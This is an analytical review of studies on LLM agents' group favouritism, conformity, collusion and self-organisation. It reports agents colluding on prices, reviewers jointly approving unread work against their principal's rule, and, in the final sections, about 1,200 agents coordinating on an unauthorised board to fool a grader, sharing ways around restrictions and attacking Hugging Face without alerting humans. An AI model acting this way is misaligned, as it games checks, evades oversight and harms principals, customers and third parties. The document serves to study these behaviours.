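The simulation in this study updated trust scores by fixed rules, so the scores are not the models' own opinions. A compliment, for example, raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15. By the end, agents trusted insiders more than outsiders by between 0.014 and 0.100, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple addition is enough to explain these gaps. The 20 agents formed 190 pairs, so the average pair met only 2.6 times in 500 turns. With Qwen3, each meeting added 0.054 more trust between agents from the same group than between agents from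 different groups. Over 2.6 meetings, that comes to 0.14, which is already more than the final gap of 0.10. The same is true of the other models. There is no sign that early favours made agents more biased later, although Lee describes small biases compounding over the 500 turns.

Not every population divided into camps, either. Lee counted two agents as linked if their average trust in each other was at least 0.6. In four of the six models, these links didn't cluster by label, even when agents could see the labels.

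### When giving has a price

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still favour their group when, unlike with a compliment, they have to give something up to do so. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square, first played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and each agent's log recorded what it had given and received.

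Chen then asked each agent to divide another ten points between an insider and an outsider, and varied whether the agent could see the log, the labels, both or neither. In one version the agent had to give away all ten points, and in the other it could keep some for itself.

Favouritism here means the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider. The label effect is the favouritism that a visible label causes when there is no log. The history effect is the favouritism that a log adds when the label is visible. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, using eight populations for each figure. The table shows nine of these models.

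| Model | Label effect, free | History effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.68 | 4.70 | 2.24 | 5.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
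| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

In the free version, most models favour their group as soon as they see a label. In the costly version, the label has a much smaller effect and history matters more. The history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and was about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. Terra's label and history effects add up to 10 points in the costly version, which means it gave every point to the insider.

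Chen concludes that the large label effect in earlier experiments arose mostly because giving was free. But much of the drop in the effect when agents could keep points comes from their giving less, rather than from dividing the points more fairly. When Chen added only the option to keep points, the model kept about four and gave the insider 2.6 more than the outsider, a split of roughly 4.3 to 1.7. About 72% of what it gave away still went to its own group. When giving was free, GPT-4.1 mini gave its own group about 81%.

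The effect of history has the same problem. Without a log, agents in the costly version kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With a log, most models kept less than 3, which left more points for favouritism. In the free version, history may seem unimportant only because the label had already pushed favouritism close to the maximum of 10.

The results with strangers are stronger evidence of favouritism in the strict sense, because the strangers had not done anything yet. Chen introduced two newcomers, and the agent knew only their labels. Shared history raised GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism towards the newcomer from its own group by about 3.5 points. The effect grew with the number of rounds played, though for Terra it peaked after only two.

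### Identity or imitation?

These agents may have acquired a group identity, as people seem to. Or they may only be copying the conduct they have seen.

Agents can go on favouring their group after the labels disappear because they recognise individual members, without having a lasting attachment to the group as a whole. When Chen hid the labels and also gave the two candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

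Chen then replaced the ten real rounds with invented ones. The table shows favouritism under four of these scripts, in the costly version with the labels hidden. In the first, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split the points evenly. In the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group favoured itself, but the insider in the final decision had always been stingy to the agent and the outsider had always been generous.

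| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
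| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

In all 18 models, favouritism nearly vanished in the second script, where everyone else split evenly, and reversed in the third. Agents attached to their group should have kept favouring it in the second script and at least hesitated to favour the other side in the third. The reversal also makes it unlikely that the models were just acting out what they had read about minimal-group experiments, in which people favour their own side.

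Chen concludes that the agents conform to the group's conduct, but they could also be repaying individuals. An agent's log records how others treated it, and insiders who favour the other group also give the agent less. An agent that repays in kind would produce the same reversal without copying anyone. In the last script, the 11 stronger OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider even though the groups favoured themselves, so for these models trust based on a partner's record outweighs the group's conduct. The four smallest models sided with the insider.

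Repayment can't be the whole explanation, though. When the log contained only the agent's own past gifts to insiders, most models still favoured insiders by about 5 points. They had received nothing to repay, so they seem to have been continuing their own earlier behaviour. Imitation, repayment and consistency may all contribute, and none requires a group identity.

For the models that split points evenly, much depends on the first moves. In live play, GPT-6 Astra gave each side five points in 590 of 592 replies. Its partners did the same, so it never saw any favouritism to copy. But it favoured insiders by 5.6 points after reading a script in which others had taken sides. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. These three are the newest models in the study, which suggests that favouritism by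 label may be fading. Astra and Sonnet could still pick it up in a population where other models take sides.

Labels may also matter more than their small effect in the costly version suggests. If agents favour their own label in the first round, everyone copies that behaviour in the second. In most of Chen's later experiments, the opening rounds used the free version, in which labels have their largest effect. History may then account for most of the favouritism at the end, even though labels started it.

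The size of these effects depends on how Chen worded the task. Rewriting it in plain prose cut GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 points to −0.10. In the free version, saying "team" instead of "group" raised the label effect to its maximum in GPT-5.4 and Terra. Deleting one sentence, which reminded the agent that it would receive nothing either way, reduced the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to 25%. In the nine stronger OpenAI models, the history effect stayed above 2 points in all four wordings, and Chen makes the strong version of the claim only for those models.

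### Betrayal and repair

Agents can reject a group that treats them badly. In another set of experiments, Chen added five scripted rounds in which two named insiders targeted the agent while the rest of the group went along with it. All 15 OpenAI models then rated their attachment to the group negatively, and between 58% and 100% of agents said they would leave. In 12 models, agents also gave much less to insiders who had not targeted them. They usually kept eight or nine points for themselves and did not give more to the other group.

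One of four things then happened: the two offenders apologised, they returned the points they had taken, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nobody did anything. By round 30, Terra favoured insiders by 2.3 points if nobody had acted, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the return of the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. In 14 of the 15 models, stated attachment to the group also recovered best after a reprimand. But with the stronger models, the victim still gave the offenders almost nothing, whichever remedy Chen used.

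Chen takes this as further evidence of conformity, since a reprimand shows what the group approves of. A simpler explanation is that the rest of the group had gone along with the abuse, and the reprimand was the only remedy in which they changed their conduct. An apology from the two offenders gives the victim no reason to expect better treatment from the others.

When one insider cheated, 14 of the 15 models gave the cheater nothing but changed their treatment of other insiders by less than a point. Claude Opus 4.6, however, re-checked its whole team after one failure in the survival game. This may be because it had to work out who was at fault, whereas Chen's log showed who had cheated. The GPT-4-generation models, the mini models and o3 treated a cheating insider 1 to 4.3 points more leniently than an outsider who had done the same, which is clear favouritism in the strict sense.

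One result didn't fit the conformity account. Chen expected agents to become more generous to the whole group after an insider won a prize and shared it, but the sharing had almost no effect except in the two smallest models. Chen attributes this to agents inferring a norm from repeated conduct rather than from a single act, which is plausible, but Chen offered this explanation only after the prediction had failed.

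### Leaving and joining

Agents' statements about leaving their group poorly predicted whether they left. In one experiment, another group mistreated the agents' group, and Chen offered each agent a move to a neutral third group in exchange for three of its ten points. All the GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra agents gave up the points to move, though none had said that it would leave. In populations without mistreatment, agents running 13 of the 15 models never gave up points to move. An agent may therefore seem loyal only because it has no better group to join.

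Agents running on most models rarely left their group for a richer one. Chen set up rich, middling and poor groups and made agents 2,304 free offers to change group. Eight of the 15 models accepted none, and six more accepted at most 10%. Agents often explained their choice by writing that the members of their group had reliably returned their support.

Agents running some models were much more likely to accept an invitation to another group. When the richest other group invited them, all GPT-4o mini agents and 93% of GPT-4o agents moved, but almost no agents running GPT-5.4, Terra or four other models did. The three Claude models accepted at most 2% of invitations. This matters to anyone trying to break up a group of agents or keep one together, because the same offer could draw away every member of one group and none of another.

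In 14 of the 15 models, agents that changed groups gave more to strangers from the new group than to strangers from the old one. Some models, including GPT-5.4 and Sol, still rewarded members of the old group that had treated them well, while Terra favoured its new group even over such members. No model punished agents for leaving their group.

Newcomers fared worse. In 11 models, agents gave about nine points to an established member and one to a newcomer. Chen describes the newcomer as starting without a record rather than facing hostility. The effect on the newcomer may be similar, though, because it can't easily build a record if nobody deals with it.

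### Whose answers do agents believe?

Agents also have to decide whose information to accept. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The nine tasks ranged from comparing line lengths to science questions and logic puzzles. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of cases. The table shows how often they did so when all seven peers belonged to one group.

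| How the peers are grouped | Own group is wrong | Other group is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The arbitrary colours produced the largest gap. Most of it came from distrust of outsiders, since the wrong answer lost about nine points when it came from the other colour and gained only three when it came from the model's own colour. The table's figures for a model's own family and for human peers don't differ significantly from 13.3%.

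People showed a larger effect in a similar experiment by Abrams and colleagues (1990). Participants accepted an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when there were no groups, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from the other group.

Distrusting outsiders made the models more accurate here, but only because the majority was always wrong. If the outsiders had been right, the same distrust would probably have led the models to give fewer correct answers.

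In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, a single peer who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues found that such an ally made almost no difference to the models when it came from the same group as the majority. Conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when the model's own group was wrong and an outsider was right, but fell from 7.6% to 5.2% when outsiders were wrong and an insider was right.

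Both shifts make sense if models tend to follow their own group's answer when the two groups disagree. When an outsider gives the right answer, the wrong answer becomes the insiders' position, and the model tends to follow it. If an insider gives the right answer instead, the model can follow a member of its own group and be correct. If this explanation is right, a correction from another company's agent could backfire even when it is true.

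Most of these effects faded when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Conformity fell to 6.7% without labels. It was 8.1% when insiders were wrong and 5.6% when outsiders were wrong, but on average neither differed significantly from the rate without labels. A small effect remained for the meaningless colours. When outsiders were wrong, an insider with the right answer still reduced conformity to 3.9%. So the bias probably matters most for agents that answer quickly to save time or money.

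Unverified credentials also affected conformity. When Soffer and colleagues called the wrong majority "safety-aligned", conformity without step-by-step reasoning rose to 19.6%, and it fell to 6.2% when they said the majority was not safety-aligned.

Similarity can have the same effect as a label. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents invented personal descriptions and had them answer questions after hearing from one peer with a similar description and one with a different description. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of professional and academic knowledge.

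| Who is right | Peers differ slightly in similarity | Peers differ as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Neither peer | 60.5% | 52.8% |
| Only the less similar peer | 71.9% | 58.0% |
| Only the more similar peer | 72.9% | 87.0% |

When the peers differed most in similarity, a correct answer from the similar peer raised accuracy by 34 percentage points, and one from the dissimilar peer raised it by only 5. Lei and colleagues also presented the same wrong answer from one peer at a time. GPT-4o adopted it 38.3% of the time from a similar peer and 30.8% from a dissimilar one. Removing the descriptions largely removed the bias.

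It isn't clear that all of this is favouritism. In one example from Lei and colleagues, the agent is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist who thinks analytically, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who relies on intuition. The agent might reasonably expect the data scientist to do better on a factual test. The study drew its descriptions from many occupations, which should reduce this problem, but comparing the choices of engineer agents with those of artist agents would test for it directly.

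The bias was stronger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate on its own, with a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects. This suggests the model relies more on the source when it knows less about the question. Lei and colleagues tried three remedies, and the simplest worked best. It told the agent to judge each answer by its accuracy and ignore any similarity to the peer. All three models they tested are now old.

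### When the other group is human

People may be the most obvious outsiders to an AI agent. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients. Option 7 gave both recipients nothing, and lower-numbered options gave points to the first and took points from the second. In one version, option 5 gave the first recipient 4 points and took 5 from the second.

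In that version, agents chose option 4.7 on average when the first recipient was an insider and the second an outsider, compared with about 6.8 when both came from the same group. They took points from outsiders to help insiders, even though the outsiders lost more than the insiders gained. Lee's agents had only withheld compliments. As in most such experiments, though, the deciding agent lost nothing by its choice.

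The bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group consisted of people. Similarly, the models tested by Soffer and colleagues followed a wrong majority more often when it consisted of AI systems, but they didn't significantly discount one that consisted of people. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to humans. The models may also have assumed that unlabelled peers were human, in which case adding the label "human" would change little.

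In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues found that language models favour text written by language models. A model could prefer such text for its style without recognising its origin, so this result alone doesn't show that models favour AI systems as a group.

The agents' restraint towards people also depends on believing that they are human. Wang and colleagues planted false notes in the agents' profiles and memories, claiming that their human partners weren't really human, and the bias returned. In the version where an insider gained exactly as much as an outsider lost, false memories lowered the average choice from option 6.7 to 3.1. The average had been 4.2 when the outsiders were openly other agents, so the deceived agents treated people slightly worse than agents had treated each other across groups.

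## When does trust inside a group become collusion against outsiders?

The mechanisms that sustain an honest partnership can also sustain a price-fixing cartel, but the cartel profits at its customers' expense. Suppose two rival shops each raise their profit from 1 to 3 by cooperating. If they share a delivery van, their combined gain of 4 comes from saving fuel. If they fix prices, it comes from their customers, who lose more than 4 in total because some of them stop buying.

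Harming outsiders isn't enough to make cooperation collusion, though. Shops that save money by sharing a van may take customers from a third shop, but few people would call that collusion. In a cartel, sellers cooperate where customers depend on them to compete. Two agents that approve each other's work without reading it do something similar, because their principal depends on each of them to reject the other's bad work.

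In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents secret tools for colluding in a game of deception and in a game about managing a shared resource. The agents colluded when it gave them an advantage, even when the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others.

### How many sellers can hold a high price?

Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and the whole market yields a profit of 1 a round at a high price. If every seller holds that price, each earns 1/n a round. A seller that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost 1, but the others then sell at cost forever, so nobody earns anything afterwards. Holding the price is worth (1/n) / (1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 1. Holding is therefore at least as good when

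δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For sellers to sustain collusion, the discount factor has to be at least 0.5 with two sellers, 0.67 with three and 0.875 with eight. Each new member reduces everyone's share while the reward for cheating stays the same, so small groups can collude more easily. Small size also makes cooperation easier for honest groups that divide a fixed gain, but not for groups where each member's benefit doesn't shrink as the group grows, such as agents that share a code library.

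Impatience may not do much to stop software agents from colluding. A seller that changes its price daily and discounts future profit by 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997, which satisfies the condition even with 3,000 sellers. If a large group of such agents fails to collude, it is more likely because its members can't agree on a price or can't tell who has cut it.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how detection affects collusion between two sellers. In the example above, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 by this formula if a rival notices a price cut only half the time. So better records of conduct, which can keep honest agents from splitting into camps, can also help a cartel catch cheats.

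### What pricing agents do

Concern about pricing algorithms is older than language models. Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied simple programs that learn by trial and error which prices are most profitable. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while, then gradually returned to the high price. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) notes that later work found this collusion broke down against a new rival, because each program had fitted its behaviour to the partner it trained with.

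Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language-model agents also keep prices high, and that innocuous phrases in their instructions affect how high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that language models are more practical sellers than the older programs, which often needed long training.

Keppo and colleagues tested how such collusion depends on the number of sellers. Their agents ran a small open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, now an old model, and were told to value the next round's profit at 95% of this round's. They could see each other's past prices but could not communicate. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. Two sellers settled at an average of $1.80, while two that valued only the current round's profit settled at the competitive price of $1.47.

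| Sellers | Discount factor needed (1 − 1/n) | Average price | Competitive price | Difference | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 0.67 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 0.75 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 0.80 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | Never settled |

Keppo and colleagues report smaller differences for the larger groups: 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers join, and the table uses these lower competitive prices. By this measure, five sellers still charged well above the competitive price, although they never settled on a common price. Three sellers reached $2.00, which is what a monopolist would charge for all three products.

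The discount factor of 0.95 was above the threshold for every group, so impatience doesn't explain why the larger groups did worse. The thresholds are a rough guide here, because undercutting in this market wins only some of the customers. Larger groups seem to have had more trouble settling on a price, judging by the number of rounds.

Pairs of sellers colluded less when they differed in patience or information. Prices were 10% above the competitive level when only one seller was patient, and 7% above it when one had less data on its rival's prices. But a difference in model size hardly mattered. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

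In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game with three to eight agents that had the same costs and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

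Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition, so the evidence depends on how far the price was above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't say how many runs it made or how the results changed between three agents and eight. The explicit agreements are much harder to explain without collusion. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat to set minimum prices in a simulated auction, without any instruction to collude.

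### Written bans and fines

A principal could tell its agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ban with enforced rules in a Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms could each produce two goods, and they colluded by dividing the market, each taking over one good.

The experiment covered six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs per condition. Without any rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion, such as a firm specialising more than two and a half times as much as it would under competition. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. In the third condition, a program monitored public market data and could warn, fine or suspend a firm that appeared to be dividing the market, and firms could regain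 good standing. Severe collusion then fell to 5.6% of runs.

The enforced rules work by changing the payoffs. If colluding brings a firm an extra profit R each round, and leads to a penalty S with probability p, then a sufficient condition for deterrence is

pS ≥ R.

If collusion brings an extra 10 a round and the chance of a penalty is 20%, the penalty has to be at least 50 to leave a firm that cares only about profit with no reason to collude. This rule doesn't depend on the agents' good intentions.

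The result may overstate how competitive the market became, because the program penalised market division and the researchers also used market division to measure collusion. Firms could have restricted output in some other way without dividing the market. The written ban may not fail in every setting either, since Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion in their pricing game.

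### Two reviewers that stop checking

Agents can also collude against their own principal. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang had pairs of agents complete ten rounds of tasks, such as testing code or extracting data. After each round, the agents judged each other's work, under instructions to reject it unless they had read their partner's complete log.

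Agents that obeyed this rule would have had to reject everything. *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that a log averaged 5,289 characters, while an agent could send at most 1,000 characters a round. Yet both agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched whether the work was correct. If agents do their tasks correctly 87% of the time, a pair that always rejects earns an average of 2.6 points a round, while a pair that always accepts earns 17.4.

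Accepting a partner's work earns an agent 10 points more than rejecting it if the work is correct, and 10 points less if it isn't. By the trust rule, the agent therefore does better on average by accepting whenever its partner is right more than half the time. But the principal asked for evidence, not a guess, and is harmed by any faulty work that gets through. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, with and without the message limit. Across the two versions, the agents rejected only a quarter of the faulty work.

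Shi, Zhang and Yang tested ten models. Rzeczpospolita reports that the two agents broke the rule together at least once in about 94% of the sequences, and in 66% of all rounds. Breaking it together became the norm in 79% of the sequences. Luo and colleagues recalculated the results for ten of the 50 sequences and found large differences between models. Gemma 4 31B pairs broke the rule in 14% of rounds, Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs in 85%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was best at the tasks, in 82%.

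Rzeczpospolita describes three routes to this outcome:

- Some pairs negotiated openly. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents did this in 90% of trials, agreeing that since the full log wouldn't fit, both would accept.
- Sometimes one agent accepted first and earned the reward, and its partner then relaxed its own standards. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5%.
- Sometimes both agents independently decided to ignore the rule, without discussing it. This was most common with Claude Opus 4.6, at 68%.

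The agents learned from accurate feedback to break the rule. An agent that rejected its partner's work usually found out afterwards that the work had been correct. Each agent wrote private notes that it carried into later rounds. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents had written a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Agents that had been rejecting work switched to accepting in the next round 63.8% of the time after writing such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

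More accurate agents make the problem worse, because a reviewer that follows the rule is then wrong more often. Luo and colleagues show that a fine for accepting faulty work would have to grow with the agents' accuracy. In this game, the fine would have to be about 57 points when agents are right 87% of the time and 980 points when they are right 99%.

They instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with rewards that depended on whether the log had arrived. On the ten sequences kept out of training, the share of rounds in which both agents broke the rule fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable loss of task accuracy. When paired with an untrained agent, a trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. So far, this method has worked in one game with one rule, and it requires a way of verifying evidence that the agents can't tamper with. The Hugging Face swarm, which Luo and colleagues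 cite as a larger example of agents working together against a check, had faked records of its own actions.

### Parallel action or agreement?

Sellers that charge the same high price, or reviewers that both approve unread work, may be similar models responding to the same situation in the same way, without having agreed on anything. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers that rely on the same pre-trained model and therefore share its biases. Cahyono cites evidence that models from the same family more often make the same choice when they can't communicate.

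This objection is strongest in the reviewing game. Accepting raises an agent's expected reward by 7.4 points whatever its partner does, so even the pairs that negotiated openly didn't have to trust each other to keep a bargain. In a pricing game, a seller that holds a high price loses money if a rival undercuts it, so it needs some reason to expect that the rival won't. That reason could be trust or a threat, but two copies of a model that both prefer high prices could also keep prices up without either.

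An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time.

| Change | Expected result if agents share a habit | Expected result if agents depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| One seller briefly cuts its price | The others ignore the cut or respond only as far as it pays in that round | The others punish the cut, then return to the high price |
| Sellers can't see each other's prices | Prices stay high | Prices fall |
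| A stranger replaces one partner | The other partner carries on as before | The other partner stops until it reaches an understanding with the stranger |

Calvano and colleagues' programs passed the first test for dependence, since they punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. For language models, the best pricing evidence comes from the second kind of test. When Keppo and colleagues gave one seller less access to its rival's prices, the increase over the competitive price fell from 22% to 7%. This suggests the sellers weren't just following a shared preference for high prices, though less data may also have changed what that seller learned about the market.

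Cahyono ran the third test on the reviewing game with three models. For each model, Cahyono took 15 pairs that had begun accepting work without the log, stopped the rewards and replaced one agent in each pair with a copy that had no memory of the game. The newcomers always rejected the work, while the agents that kept their memory still accepted it in 73% of their verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

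Most of the behaviour therefore seems to be a habit that agents carry to a new partner. When Cahyono told the GPT-6 Luna agents that they had a new partner, they accepted just as often, and none mentioned the change in their reasons. The partner still had some influence, since Gemini agents had accepted every time with their old partners.

The old habit also made collusion more likely to return. When the rewards continued after a replacement, Gemini pairs with one experienced agent colluded again within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 for two agents without memory. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs across the three models when the newcomer came from another model family.

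These agents weren't protecting their partners. When Cahyono planted faulty work and removed the message limit so that full logs could get through, the agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Models may show something closer to loyalty in other settings, since researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2026 that language models sometimes protect other models.

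Agents' stated motives alone can't show whether they are colluding. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the stated reasoning of nine models with their behaviour in markets of two and three sellers. The most collusive model's stated reasoning accurately reflected its intention to cooperate but misrepresented how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched how it set its prices still charged more than the competitive price. Agents may also discuss collusion without acting on it, so *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing teams of agents, examines their actions and the damage to the team's shared goal.

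A high price harms customers equally whether it comes from an agreement or a shared habit, and Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should judge the outcome. But the cause affects which remedy will work. Closing a private channel or keeping the agents apart could break up a cartel that depends on communication, but it would do little about copies of a model that all tend to set high prices. In the reviewing game, replacing one agent left its partner's habit intact. Erasing both agents' memories after the rewards had stopped ended the collusion in every pair. When the rewards continued, however, DeepSeek pairs with erased memories were colluding again within five rounds.

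## What have large populations of agents done when they organised themselves?

The sellers and reviewers that colluded in experiments worked in groups of two to eight that researchers had put together. In the summer of 2026, much larger populations organised themselves. About 1,200 OpenAI agents built a community around a message board that nobody had authorised, and 100 Google DeepMind agents divided over whether to cheat. Nobody had assigned group labels to either population.

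### A message board for 1,200 agents

The board grew out of a test of hacking skills. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But an estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass.

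On 8 July, one of these agents found a place where other agents would see its messages, and asked for help. The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

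Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an earlier channel of this kind, an obscure German wiki where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 18,000 posts. In mid-June, they used it to ask for answers, pool results and exchange ways around their restrictions.

The agents on the July board soon learned to produce flags without solving their tasks. But they believed a grader would read the record of their actions and fail them for it, so they set out to find a general way to fool the grader. This goal suited a large group because every agent could use the same method of cheating. Newcomers added labour without reducing the others' gains, whereas new members of a cartel take a share of its profit.

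### Coordinators, owners and vetoes

The agent that founded the board had a limited budget. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the founder gave it its notes. The newcomer became the main coordinator, though nobody had given it any authority. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that could be traced back to the coordinator.

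Other agents became recruiters or took charge of projects. The agents called themselves a "collective" and each other "peers", and developed rules for sharing resources. A file could have an owner, for example, and any agent could call for a hold or veto a plan.

These rules sometimes worked well. When a file the whole team needed disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate with a copy hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to. The teammate checked what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent. A third found that somebody had changed its work despite a hold, and suspected a reckless or malicious peer.

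Conventions could also spread without an order from a coordinator. One agent created a personal mailbox that never received a message. A few hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and asked its peers to put their replies in its mailbox. Mailboxes caught on, and at least one agent copied the idea after seeing another agent's mailbox.

### Sacrifice for the group

Some experiments put an agent's own task at risk. To find out how the grader worked, an agent had to submit its task and arrange for information to reach the board afterwards. The agent could fail the task if something went wrong, and because submitting ended its run, it would never see the result even if the experiment succeeded.

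Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that the agent had already spoiled its chances and that the experiment would save hundreds of others. It added, "please honor commit". The agent wrote that its gut feeling was to keep its remaining budget, but that fairness meant going ahead. It appears to have agreed.

Most of these volunteers thought they had little to lose. Many had already seen their flag by illegitimate means and expected the grader to disqualify them. But as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI didn't check how agents had obtained their flags, so any agent that had its flag could have passed by submitting it. The agent that first proposed the grader experiments decided the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit, and removed its own version minutes before submitting.

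Direct reciprocity explains little of this behaviour, because an agent whose run has ended can't be repaid. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, and didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the board without contributing. Training may partly explain the behaviour, though the investigation didn't cover that question. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

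### Who joined the attack and who refused

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find information about the grader there. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, although some took part only briefly.

An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or return a favour. An agent could have several motives. Agents talked a lot about the collective, but most also expected the attack to help with their own tasks.

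Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but few acted on their doubts. One went ahead because its task seemed impossible and its peers were already doing it. Of those that did act on their doubts, one recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another continued to attack but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

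No agent is known to have alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some agents reported problems to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

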